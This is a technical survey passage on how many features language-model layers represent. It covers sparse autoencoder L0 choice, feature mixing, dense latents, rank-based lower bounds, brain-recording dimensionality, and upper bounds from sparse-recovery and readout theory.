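The smallest case has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an autoencoder that can use only one latent at a time. Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, both features are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. With one latent for each feature, the autoencoder misses one of them whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso change the first latent to a mix of features 1 and 2 in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4. This raises the error on single-feature inputs from 0 to 0.31 but lowers it on joint inputs from 1 to 0.08, so the average falls to 0.15.

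The error falls to zero if the first latent stays the same and the second points halfway between the two features. The autoencoder then has one latent for feature 1 and one for the combination, but none for feature 2.

Their general proof starts from the correct dictionary and adds a small amount ε of feature j to latent i. Let A be the event that latent i is active and feature j is present, but feature j's own latent has missed the cut. On those inputs the tilted latent recovers some of the missing feature. The slope of the expected error at ε = 0 is

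−2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. The slope is negative whenever A can happen. On all other inputs, any extra error grows only as ε², so a small enough tilt always helps. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and training will move away from it.

The theorem doesn't quite match the experiments. It covers an autoencoder without biases, where two features occurring together is enough to cause mixing. In an experiment with five features, a true L0 of 2 and an autoencoder L0 of 1.8, uncorrelated features did not mix, and positively correlated features mixed positively. When feature 0 was less likely to occur alongside the others, the other features' latents included a negative amount of it, which the formula above does not predict. A likely explanation is that the biases in a full autoencoder can supply the average amount of a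 missing feature. Mixing would then help only if the feature is more or less common than usual when the latent is active.

Negative mixing could matter a great deal in language because most topics rarely appear together with most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

It is also easier to recover from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. The autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to the true value of 11. When L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong. For cases where the true value is unknown, the forum post also suggests adding two reconstruction errors, one computed at a low L0 and one at a high L0. With a suitable balance between them, this recovered all 20 features in the toy model.

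### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody can compare a language model's learned dictionary with the true one, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a symptom of mixing. If many latents each contain some of the same feature, their directions will overlap. The proposed measure is the average overlap between all pairs of latents in a dictionary of h latents:

c_dec = (2 / (h(h − 1))) Σ_{i<j} |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

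Here wᵢ is the learned direction of latent i. If latents i and j are otherwise perpendicular but contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of a shared feature, their cosine is γᵢγⱼ, so mixing raises the average cosine. One trains autoencoders at different values of L0 and looks for the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to 11 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions and so overlapped from the start.

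The language-model tests used BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens each, at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked c_dec against a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a classifier can detect a labelled property of the text from only a few latents. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing was most accurate at about the same L0.

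For autoencoders trained on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which is too low on this evidence.

An L0 of 200 is about a tenth of the width of either model (2,304 for Gemma and 2,048 for Llama). The assumption that k is far below d survives, though with less room than an L0 in the dozens would suggest. (The local dimension could still be much lower than 200, since the strengths may vary together.)

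The agreement between the two measures is decent evidence for the figure of 200, because c_dec uses no labels and probing does not measure overlap. But at layer 5 of Gemma, the c_dec curve is nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and its lowest point is somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum. c_dec also relies on true features overlapping very little. If a model represented "dog" and "wolf" by similar directions, the dictionary with the least overlap might not be the right one.

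### Can one L0 be right for every token?

Some tokens need more features than others. The token that marks the beginning of a text is an extreme case, because it should need very few. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that its activation is always identical, so it should be easy to reconstruct, and an autoencoder could use more latents on harder tokens instead.

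Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, built an autoencoder that sets k separately for each input. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of passages from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation of the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72. A higher predicted rating gives a larger k. In an example from Pythia-160M, k rose from 103 on the simplest passages to 394 on the most complex.

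The second number is more than half of that model's width of 768. A measured k that large would challenge the assumption that k is far below d, but this one comes from a formula that converts a score into k, and the designers set the formula's minimum, maximum and steepness. The ratings also describe whole passages, not single tokens. Yao and colleagues report lower reconstruction error than autoencoders with a fixed k across ten language models, but the toy models above give reason to doubt that kind of evidence.

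The number of active features can vary between tokens and still have a true average. It varied between inputs in the toy models too, where "true L0" meant the mean, and BatchTopK allows for this variation. The objection does rule out reading 200 as the number of features on each token. It also suggests that a TopK autoencoder, which uses the same k for every token, must have k set too low for some tokens and too high for others, even if k is right on average.

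A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at how strongly training activations projected onto each latent's direction. Most projections were closer to zero with an L0 of 750 than with an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate hump of large projections appeared. They suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK applies a single cutoff to all latents, whereas JumpReLU can adjust the cutoff for each one. Consistent with this, JumpReLU held up better in the probing tests at high L0.

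With more realistic synthetic data, it is less clear that an autoencoder has a single correct L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34, and many of its features belong to hierarchies. No autoencoder came close to recovering all the features at any L0. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their best-matching feature, but also made them fire more often when that feature was absent.

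*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained five sparse autoencoder designs at L0 values from 15 to 45 and scored them against known features. The F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell steadily as L0 rose for four designs, but peaked at an L0 of around 25 to 30 for the fifth, Matryoshka. A correlation-based score rose gently or levelled off over the same range. Even when the true features are known, then, two reasonable scores can be highest at different values of L0.

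### L0 and the width of the dictionary

The figure of 200 also comes from dictionaries with 32,768 latents. To test the effect of dictionary size, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the toy model with 50 features. These should learn the 25 most common features. On average, 7.6 of those are active at once, compared with 11 of all 50. The latents were cleanest, and c_dec lowest, near an L0 of 7.6. They were still imperfect, because a dictionary with too few latents can also reduce its reconstruction error by mixing in features it has no room for. The best L0 is therefore lower for a narrower dictionary, and for 32,768 latents it may be below the number of features that Gemma uses on a token.

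A reader of the forum post asked what an autoencoder should aim for if a model has a nearly infinite number of features whose importance or frequency falls off as a power law. He also asked whether the two-error method could capture the unimportant tail. Chanin replied that width and L0 are separate parameters and that one should try to get both right. Capturing nearly infinite features would take a nearly infinite dictionary whatever the L0, but one could hope that only a small, finite number of them are active on any given input. The reader then said he had confused L0 with dictionary size.

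Chanin's distinction is correct by definition, since n and k are different numbers. But the average number of active features is the sum of their firing rates, so the hope depends on the rates in the tail falling quickly enough for that sum to stay finite. The experiment with 25 latents also shows that L0 and width interact in practice, so the best L0 at one width can't be reused at every width.

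Making the dictionary as wide as possible can also cause problems. In earlier toy experiments that Chanin describes in the same exchange, some autoencoders with more latents than there were features learned latents for combinations, such as "red triangle" alongside "red" and "triangle". Others learned duplicate latents or left the spare ones unused. Wider dictionaries also have more feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should because a more specific latent fires instead.

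### Latents that are active on a tenth of all tokens

Some latents in trained autoencoders are not sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. They found that these dense latents reflect something in the activations, though researchers had suspected they were by-products of training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left of the activations. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. The experiment doesn't show that each dense latent is a meaningful feature.

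Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair describes a single line, just as "hot" and "cold" features could equally be one "temperature" feature. This pairing is strongest among latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens.

What they encode depends on the layer:

- In early layers, some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others respond to nouns, verbs and other words with substantial meaning. Latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model.
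- In middle layers, some pairs appear to follow whichever topics are current in the text. One pair separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
- In the last layers, some promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others have little direct effect on which token comes next, but a few of these help to control how confident the model's prediction is.

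The topic-following pairs make features harder to count. Sun and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations along these directions and asked a language model which side of the pair the resulting text resembled. The model was undecided in about 2 to 5% of cases for the best pairs when it was given examples from the same passage, and in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. If these directions do represent different concepts in different passages, a list that gives each direction one fixed meaning would miss most of what they do. Sun and colleagues do not rule out that the directions have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

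Dense latents add far more to L0 than to the size of the dictionary. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens adds 0.2 to the average L0, as much as 20,000 latents that each fire once in 100,000 tokens. At layer 25, the 21 dense latents for initial letters made up 20% of all dense latents, so about 105 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents were dense. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least ten to the average L0, though they make up only 0.6% of the dictionary. If most of them form opposite pairs, they describe only 50 or 60 lines.

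It is less certain how many true features the dense latents correspond to. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even when the signals are real, several dense latents that are often active together can span the right subspace without aligning with the individual features in it.

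## What is the smallest number of features that the measured dimensions allow?

If Gemma uses about 200 features on an average token, it must represent at least 200 features in total. This bound is weak because different tokens use different features. The global linear dimension reflects all the tokens at once, so it usually gives a higher bound.

### Deriving the bounds

Take the sparse linear model without noise, h = Wf. Every activation is a combination of the n columns of W, so the whole cloud of activations lies in the space that those columns span. A space spanned by n vectors has at most n dimensions. If the cloud has global linear dimension r, then

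n ≥ r

An offset that is the same on every input can add one dimension if we count dimensions from the origin, so the bound becomes n ≥ r − 1. Subtracting the mean activation removes the offset, so we usually take r to be the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues.

The other bound is n ≥ L0, which holds on every input because the active features are among the n features. The local dimension can't improve the lower bound, since it never exceeds the global one. L0 occasionally gives a better bound than r, as when all three arrows in the plane are active and L0 is 3 but r is only 2. But if k is far below d, as most researchers assume for language models, r will normally be much larger than L0. Gemma-2-2b has a width of 2,304, so a full-rank covariance matrix would raise the lower bound from 200 to 2,304.

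*SynthSAEBench*, the synthetic dataset with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, shows that both bounds can be far below the true number of features. Its L0 of 34 gives n ≥ 34. If the directions span the whole space, its global dimension gives n ≥ 768, less than 5% of the true number.

A sample of N tokens gives a covariance matrix of rank at most N − 1, so the sample needs more tokens than the layer has neurons. A sample that is too small or contains no computer code can only lower the bound.

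The participation ratio also gives a valid lower bound. If r eigenvalues λ₁, …, λᵣ are nonzero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ λᵢ)² ≤ r Σ λᵢ²

Dividing by Σ λᵢ² shows that the participation ratio is at most r, and therefore at most n. It equals r only if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, and in practice it can be far smaller. For example, if a layer has 4,096 dimensions and the variance along the j-th principal axis is proportional to 1/j, the rank is 4,096 but the participation ratio is about 48.

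### Saturation at the width

The rank of the covariance matrix cannot exceed the layer's width, d. In a layer of width 4,096, a full-rank covariance matrix shows only that the number of features, n, is at least 4,096. The measurement would be the same whether the layer had 5,000 features, where the bound is 82% of the true number, or 5 million, where it is less than 0.1%.

The global linear dimension can't exceed d, so it can never show that a layer uses superposition, which requires n to be greater than d. A rank below d doesn't rule out superposition either. For example, a hundred rays in a plane have rank 2 however wide the layer is.

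### Noise and features that vary together

The bound n ≥ r fails if there is noise. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 has only three features, with perpendicular directions and a variance of 1 each, and every neuron has a little independent noise. The covariance matrix then has full rank, so the bound would give n ≥ 4,096, even though n is 3.

The participation ratio is less sensitive to weak noise, but noise can still raise it above the true number of features, which is three here. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each neuron, the ratio is about 3.9. At 0.1, it is about 557. The noise in each neuron is still small, but its total variance across 4,096 neurons is much larger than the variance from the three features.

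Counting only the eigenvalues that stand out from the noise excludes rare features as well as noise. A feature that has strength 1 on one token in 100,000 contributes a variance of about 0.00001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes ten times as much variance in every direction.

A language model gives essentially the same activation whenever it reads the same text, so it lacks the kind of noise found in a brain's neurons. But real activations are unlikely to be exact sums of a fixed list of features. Shi and colleagues add a residual to the linear model for noise or structure that the features leave out, and this residual can also fill dimensions. A full-rank covariance matrix therefore supports n ≥ d only if the residual is negligible or we count its contents as further features. The bound also requires each feature to have a single direction, since one curved feature can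 fill many dimensions.

Features that vary together have the opposite effect. If feature 2 is always c times as strong as feature 1, their joint contribution is

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = f₁(w₁ + c w₂)

If the strengths of two features always keep the same ratio, their sum lies along a single direction, so together they add only one dimension. The bound still holds, but it is lower than it would be if the features varied separately. Two features that are always present together but have independent strengths still fill two dimensions.

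A network may not represent such features separately, however. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on six features in three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but their strengths were independent. When each pair was active on about 5% of inputs or fewer, the network arranged all six features in a hexagon. When each was active on 25 to 50% of inputs, the network stored only the sum of the two features in each pair. It arguably represented three features instead of six, because the layer's activations did not distinguish the members of a pair. On that count, n itself fell, whereas only the bound falls when strengths are proportional.

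### How much of a dimension does each feature get?

Since n features can share fewer than n dimensions, one can ask what fraction of a dimension each of them gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this fraction the feature's capacity and define it as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all n features, including feature i. A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls as they overlap more with it. A feature that the layer drops has a zero vector, and its capacity is set to 0. For vectors of length 1, capacity is the fraction that gave 2/3 for each arrow in the triangle. A regular pentagon in a plane gives 2/5 per feature, and a tetrahedron in three dimensions gives 3/4.

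Capacity also has a statistical meaning. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between feature i's true strength and the projection of h onto wᵢ. In the pentagon, a plain projection therefore captures only 40% of the variance in a feature's strength. (A nonlinear decoder can do better when few features are active.)

The capacities always add up to at most the rank of W. To see why, let G = WᵀW be the n × n matrix of inner products, and let gᵢ be its i-th column. Then

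Cᵢ = Gᵢᵢ² / |gᵢ|²

The columns of G span a space of dimension r, the rank of W. Let P be the matrix that projects onto this space, and let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Since gᵢ already lies in the space, Gᵢᵢ = gᵢ · eᵢ = gᵢ · Peᵢ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, Gᵢᵢ² is at most |gᵢ|² |Peᵢ|², so Cᵢ is at most |Peᵢ|², which equals Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, and so

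Σᵢ Cᵢ ≤ Σᵢ Pᵢᵢ = r ≤ d

The capacities add up to r only if the directions are spread evenly within each group of overlapping features. For example, two arrows of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have a capacity of 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6 in two dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues also give an alternative definition that first rescales the space to even out the directions, so that the capacities always add up to r.

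Neither version limits n. If features share 4,096 dimensions fully and equally, each has a capacity of 0.82 when there are 5,000 of them and about 0.0008 when there are 5 million. Computing even one feature's capacity requires the full dictionary, because the denominator includes every other feature in the layer. Without it, we can't estimate n by measuring a few typical features and dividing the width by their average capacity.

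The toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solve shows how the same total capacity can be divided among different numbers of features. Its task is to compute a sum of squared features, each weighted by its importance. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed a distribution is, which rises as features become sparser. With six features and three neurons, if the kurtosis is below 3, the optimum gives one dimension each to the three most important features and drops the others. If the features are equally important and each is active on 10% of inputs, with strengths spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis is 18 and each of the six gets half a dimension. The rank is 3 and the capacities add up to 3 in both cases, but the layer represents three features in the first case and six in the second.

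In the sparse case, their formulas also give the optimum when one feature's importance differs from that of the other five. That feature gets a whole dimension if it is at least 2.1 times as important as each of the others, and is not represented if it is less than about 0.18 times as important.

### Does counting regions give a better bound?

The rank saturates because it describes the whole cloud with a single flat space. The number of local pieces has no such limit. To test whether that makes it a better guide to the number of features, suppose that a layer really consisted of 32,000 regions with ten directions each, the size of the largest mixtures of factor analyzers fitted to Gemma and Llama. How many features would that require?

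There could be as few as 18 features. There are 43,758 ways to choose 10 directions out of 18, so every region could use a different set. With 17 directions there are only 19,448 ways, which is not enough. The regions' centers need not require any more directions. If a region contains the inputs on which a certain ten features are active, its center is the sum of those ten directions, each weighted by its feature's average strength, so it lies in their span.

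At the other extreme, no two regions share a direction and each center is its own feature, so each of the 352,000 vectors in the mixture would count as a separate feature. Both cases have the same number of regions with the same dimension, so the number of features depends entirely on how much the regions share.

The region count gives a much weaker lower bound than the rank. Eighteen features can span at most 18 dimensions, so if the covariance matrix has full rank for reasons other than noise, the rank already rules out such extreme sharing. Even a billion regions of ten directions would require only 41 features, and the bound would exceed 4,096 only with more than 10²⁹ regions.

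Comparing the regions' subspaces could be more informative than counting them. If every region's directions came from the same set of 18, two regions' subspaces would share five or six directions on average. Unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces in a layer thousands of neurons wide would be nearly perpendicular. But partial overlap would be hard to interpret, because separate features can also have similar directions.

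### Lower bounds from large recordings of the cortex

In brain recordings, d is the number of neurons recorded, so researchers can raise the upper limit on r by recording more neurons. A recording of 100 neurons can show at most 100 dimensions, even if the brain's activity has more. But individual neurons are noisy, and noise alone can give a recording full rank, so the useful quantity is the number of dimensions that contain a repeatable signal.

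One way to find these dimensions is to split the neurons into two groups and look for activity patterns that both groups share, since independent noise in one group won't predict activity in the other. In recordings of about 11,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex, made without visual stimulation, the first 128 shared patterns contained 86% of the repeatable variance. Around 9% of the variance in the 512th pattern was repeatable. The data therefore support a lower bound in the hundreds. The number of reliably measurable patterns rose with the number of neurons analysed.

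After removing variation unrelated to the images, Fadanni and colleagues estimate that responses to a set of 2,800 natural images lie in a nearly flat space of about 150 dimensions. Leaving that variation in raised the estimates, and raised them much more for sets of only 32 images. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* explains that noisy responses are particularly hard to analyse when a dataset has more neurons than trials.

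Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) recorded one million neurons across the mouse cortex for *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behavior, but the total number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons recorded, without levelling off. Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory made the recording, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier views of the brain's dimensionality may have reflected how few neurons researchers could record.

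Manley and colleagues take the growth in dimensionality to mean that the cortex represents more and more internal variables with no immediate effect on behavior. This follows if each variable is represented along its own direction, but fewer variables could account for the same dimensions if some are represented along curves.

*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reports that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons, if the statistics of their covariances stay the same as more neurons are added. A simple case shows why. If N neurons have equal variance and the root-mean-square correlation between pairs is ρ, the participation ratio is

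N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²)

With ρ = 0.05, this gives a participation ratio of 80 for 100 neurons, 385 for 10,000 and just under 400 for a million. The two findings can both be true because the participation ratio gives little weight to weak dimensions. A larger recording can keep revealing weak but repeatable dimensions, which raise the lower bound on n, while the participation ratio hardly changes.

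## How many features could a layer hold, given how few are active at once?

A full-rank covariance matrix implies that the number of features, n, is at least the layer's width, d, but no measurement of rank can give an upper bound on n. L0, the number of features active at once, looks more useful for finding an upper bound, because active features interfere with one another and a layer of fixed width can tolerate only a limited amount of interference.

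In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model with a width of 1,024. The autoencoder's average L0 was 218.3, and 28,665 of its latents were alive, meaning they fired on more than one token in 100,000. These figures make a convenient test case for whether a layer of that width could hold 28,665 features with about 218 active at once.

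### Why L0 alone sets no limit

Suppose that at most k features are active on any input, and that two different lists of strengths, f and f′, give the same activation. Then W(f − f′) = 0. Since f − f′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some 2k or fewer columns of W must be linearly dependent. A layer with d ≥ 2k can avoid this for any number of features. Give each feature i its own number tᵢ, and the direction

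wᵢ = (1, tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢ^(d−1))

Any d of these directions are linearly independent, so every combination of k active features and their strengths has its own activation. With 218 active features, a width of 436 is enough, whether n is a thousand or a trillion. (Nonnegative strengths sometimes need even less. The three arrows in the plane allow two active features in two dimensions.)

However, this construction requires high precision. If a million values of tᵢ lie between 0 and 1, neighbouring directions are almost parallel, so a tiny error in the activation changes which features seem to be active. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a code that stores the k strengths together with their features' k index numbers. That code is very compact, but one corrupted index turns a feature into an unrelated one.

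Limited precision limits the number of features a layer can hold. If each of the layer's d neurons has only L distinguishable values, the layer has at most L^d distinguishable activations. Shi and colleagues state this counting argument in terms of range and resolution. Every set of k active features needs at least one activation of its own, so the number of ways to choose k features out of n cannot exceed L^d. For a layer with 1,024 neurons and 218 active features, this allows at most about 2,200 features with two values per neuron, and about 17 trillion with 256.

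Even these ceilings assume a decoder that can look up any activation in an enormous table. Real decoders are more limited, and which one we choose can matter even for a one-dimensional layer. Shi and colleagues give the example h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Applying a ReLU to h and to −h recovers both features except when they are active together. At p = 0.01, this captures 99% of each feature's variance. No linear decoder captures more than half, however small p is. If we count a feature as represented only when the decoder captures at least 90% of its variance, the layer represents two features with the ReLU decoder and none with a linear one.

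### Sparse optimisation

The most powerful practical decoders search for a sparse explanation of each activation. The standard method finds the list of strengths f with the smallest total absolute strength among those that satisfy Wf = h. It recovers every k-sparse list exactly if W roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector, a condition called restricted isometry. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability at a width of order k log(n/k). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) starts from this classical result.

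With an unspecified constant C, the condition and its solution for n are

d = C k ln(n/k), n = k e^(d/(Ck))

The number of features therefore grows exponentially with d/k. This makes the formula very sensitive to C. With a width of 1,024 and an L0 of 218.3, n is about 2,300 if C is 2, about 23,800 if C is 1, and about 2.6 million if C is ½.

The logarithm is consistent with the earlier result that a width of 2k is enough, because that result assumes exact arithmetic, which permits directions that are almost parallel. A decoder needs the extra width if its errors must stay in proportion to the noise. Vompa cites a matching lower bound for this stable kind of recovery.

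Elhage and colleagues used such lower bounds on width to derive upper bounds on superposition. Their toy networks decode with one matrix and a ReLU, which is much weaker than sparse optimisation, so they should not be able to recover more features than it can at the same width. The comparison is not fully strict, though, because the recovery theorem covers every sparse input, while the toy networks minimise their average error and can fail on rare combinations.

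### One thresholding step

A single network layer can multiply by a matrix, add a bias and apply a ReLU, but it cannot run a full optimisation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a decoder built from those three operations, ReLU(WᵀWf + b), for features that are either 0 or 1. They count it as successful if its output is nonzero for exactly the active features.

A rough calculation shows where the limit comes from. Two random directions of length 1 have an inner product with mean square 1/d. If k features are active at strength 1, they therefore add interference with a standard deviation of about √(k/d) to each reading. The total number of features doesn't appear in this expression. It matters only because more inactive features give more chances for an unusually large error. The largest of n such errors is around √(2k ln n / d). Keeping it below a threshold of ½ requires

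k < d / (8 ln n)

Arranging the features better does not remove this dependence on k. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that for n features in d dimensions, any linear readout that reads each feature at its correct strength has an average squared interference of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)) over all pairs of features. This bound approaches 1/d as n grows. With 28,665 features in 1,024 dimensions, the bound is already close to that limit, and doubling the number of features would raise it by less than 2%.

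Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version for random inputs. They assume that features are active independently and equally often, and that their directions spread evenly through the space with little overlap. The step then finds the right features on nearly every input if the average k is well below d/log n. For the Pythia figures, d/ln n is about 100, and a k of 218 is more than twice that. With its explicit constants, the theorem is stricter still. Even with the smallest possible overlap, it guarantees 99% success only up to an average of about three active features.

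That guarantee may be pessimistic, but with 218 features active, the errors would still be severe. With random directions and equal strengths, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so around 14% of the inactive features, or nearly 4,000, would exceed a threshold of ½ and wrongly appear active. About 30 of the 218 active features would fall below the threshold and be missed. If Pythia represents 28,665 features with 218 active at once, it must arrange them better than randomly or read them in some other way.

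Succeeding on every possible input is harder still. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their decoder with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every pair has an inner product of 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one, so a threshold of 4/7 separates them. If four are active, both readouts can be exactly 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination and the guarantee holds only up to three. They also show a set of six active features that thresholding recovers perfectly because the interference partly cancels.

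Such arrangements, in which all pairs overlap equally and the directions spread evenly, are called equiangular tight frames. Their worst-case limit grows as √d. For random Gaussian directions, the guarantee is of order √(d/log n). At a width of 1,024, some set of at most 109 active features will almost certainly make the step fail, whatever biases it uses, even if the layer has only 1,024 features.

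### One linear readout for every input

A linear readout drops the ReLU and estimates the strength of feature i as bᵢ · h, with one fixed vector bᵢ per feature. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be if every estimate has an error below ε on every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log n/ε² is enough. At a fixed tolerance, the width can't be much smaller than this, since it must be at least of order

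(k² / log k) log(n/k)

The required width grows as k² because the estimates must be accurate on every input. In the worst case, the errors from all k active features add up in the same direction, so each feature may contribute only about ε/k. Typical overlaps between random directions shrink as 1/√d, where d is the width, so making them k times smaller requires k² times the width.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout vectors need not equal the feature directions. Garg and colleagues put all the products bᵢ · wⱼ into an n × n matrix, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that such a matrix must have some large off-diagonal entries if its rank is low. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of n/(4k + 1) features, which shows that interfering pairs are common. A theorem about graphs then shows that at least one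 feature's estimate receives a contribution larger than ε/k in absolute value from each of 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, and an input with those k features active pushes the error above ε.

For on/off features, even with a bias and a ReLU on each readout, the number of dimensions needed still grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features. This agrees with the worst-case limits of around √d active features for the thresholding step.

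The lower bound doesn't formally apply to the Pythia figures, however. It requires n to exceed 5k³/ε², which is about 207 million for 218 active features and a tolerance of ½. Garg and colleagues consider this condition unimportant because they are mainly interested in k no larger than order log n, but here k is 218 and ln n is only about 10 for 28,665 features. The version for on/off features doesn't apply either, because it requires k to be below √n, or about 169.

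Garg and colleagues also construct a layer in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel but a linear readout still works. They add one large vector to every feature direction and a second, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout vector. The added vectors hardly affect the products bᵢ · wⱼ. The construction needs long vectors and extra width, but it shows that two features can both be readable even when the angle between their directions is small.

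### Typical inputs are much easier

Vompa replaces the demand for success on every input with a high probability of success on any one set of active features. Without noise, random directions achieve this if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The width now grows linearly with k, because interference from randomly oriented features mostly cancels and its typical size grows as √k. There is no conflict with the result of Garg and colleagues. A layer can succeed on almost every set of active features and still fail on a few unlucky ones.

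For the Pythia figures, the formula requires a width of about 27,000, with a tolerance of ½ and a 1% chance of failure. A width of 1,024 would guarantee success with only eight active features. These guarantees are conservative, so decoding may still be possible when they aren't met. The table shows what different results imply for 28,665 features at a width of 1,024.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | How the limit scales | Active features allowed |
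|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | All | d of order k log(n/k) | About 208 if C is 1 |
| One thresholding step, evenly spread directions | Nearly all random inputs | k well below d/log n | Average of about 3 guaranteed |
| One thresholding step, Gaussian directions | All | k of order √(d/log n) guaranteed | At least 1, at most 108 |
| One thresholding step, equiangular tight frame | All | k of order √d | 16, if such an arrangement exists |
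| Linear readout, error below ½ | All | d nearly quadratic in k | 2 guaranteed by a random construction |
| Linear readout, error below ½ | Any one set, with 99% probability | d of order k log n | 8 guaranteed |

Vompa assumes that the directions are random and independent of both the features' strengths and which features are active. In a trained network, the same text shapes both the directions and the combinations of features that occur. This could help if training keeps apart the features that often interfere, or hurt if related features share similar directions.

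Trained dictionaries seem to allow fewer active features than random ones in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices: 24 decoders from published sparse autoencoders and 16 weight matrices from the feed-forward layers of a model. In each, it took 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random matrix of the same shape before some feature became impossible to recover with any thresholded linear rule. Under the best linear readout, the average squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, while random matrices were within 0.05% of it. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came much closer to the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned. The recovery limits are worst cases over feature strengths, and they don't show how often recovery fails on ordinary text.

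The limit on the number of features also depends on the decoder. A standard sparse autoencoder reads features from activations in one step, but Vompa points to work showing that transformers, the architecture of most language models, can in principle carry out iterative sparse decoding over several layers. A model could then use features that the autoencoder cannot read. In that case, the limits for one-step decoders would still apply to what the autoencoder can find, but not to how many features the model has.

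### What training finds worthwhile

Training may not give a feature a direction even when the layer could hold it. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) investigated this by training the toy network of Elhage and colleagues at many widths. Their main experiment had 10,000 features, all equally important and equally likely to be active, with an average of 50 active at once.

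In narrow layers, the network represented some features with directions of appreciable length and gave the rest almost no length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width increased, the network represented more features, until it represented all 10,000. It always represented more features than the layer had dimensions, even at widths where it dropped most of the features.

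Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing two costs. In their set-up, strengths range evenly from 0 to 2. Dropping a feature costs an average squared error of about

(4/3)(k/n)

regardless of width. If the network represents all the features, the interference costs each one about

(2/3)(k²/(nd)) ln(n/k)

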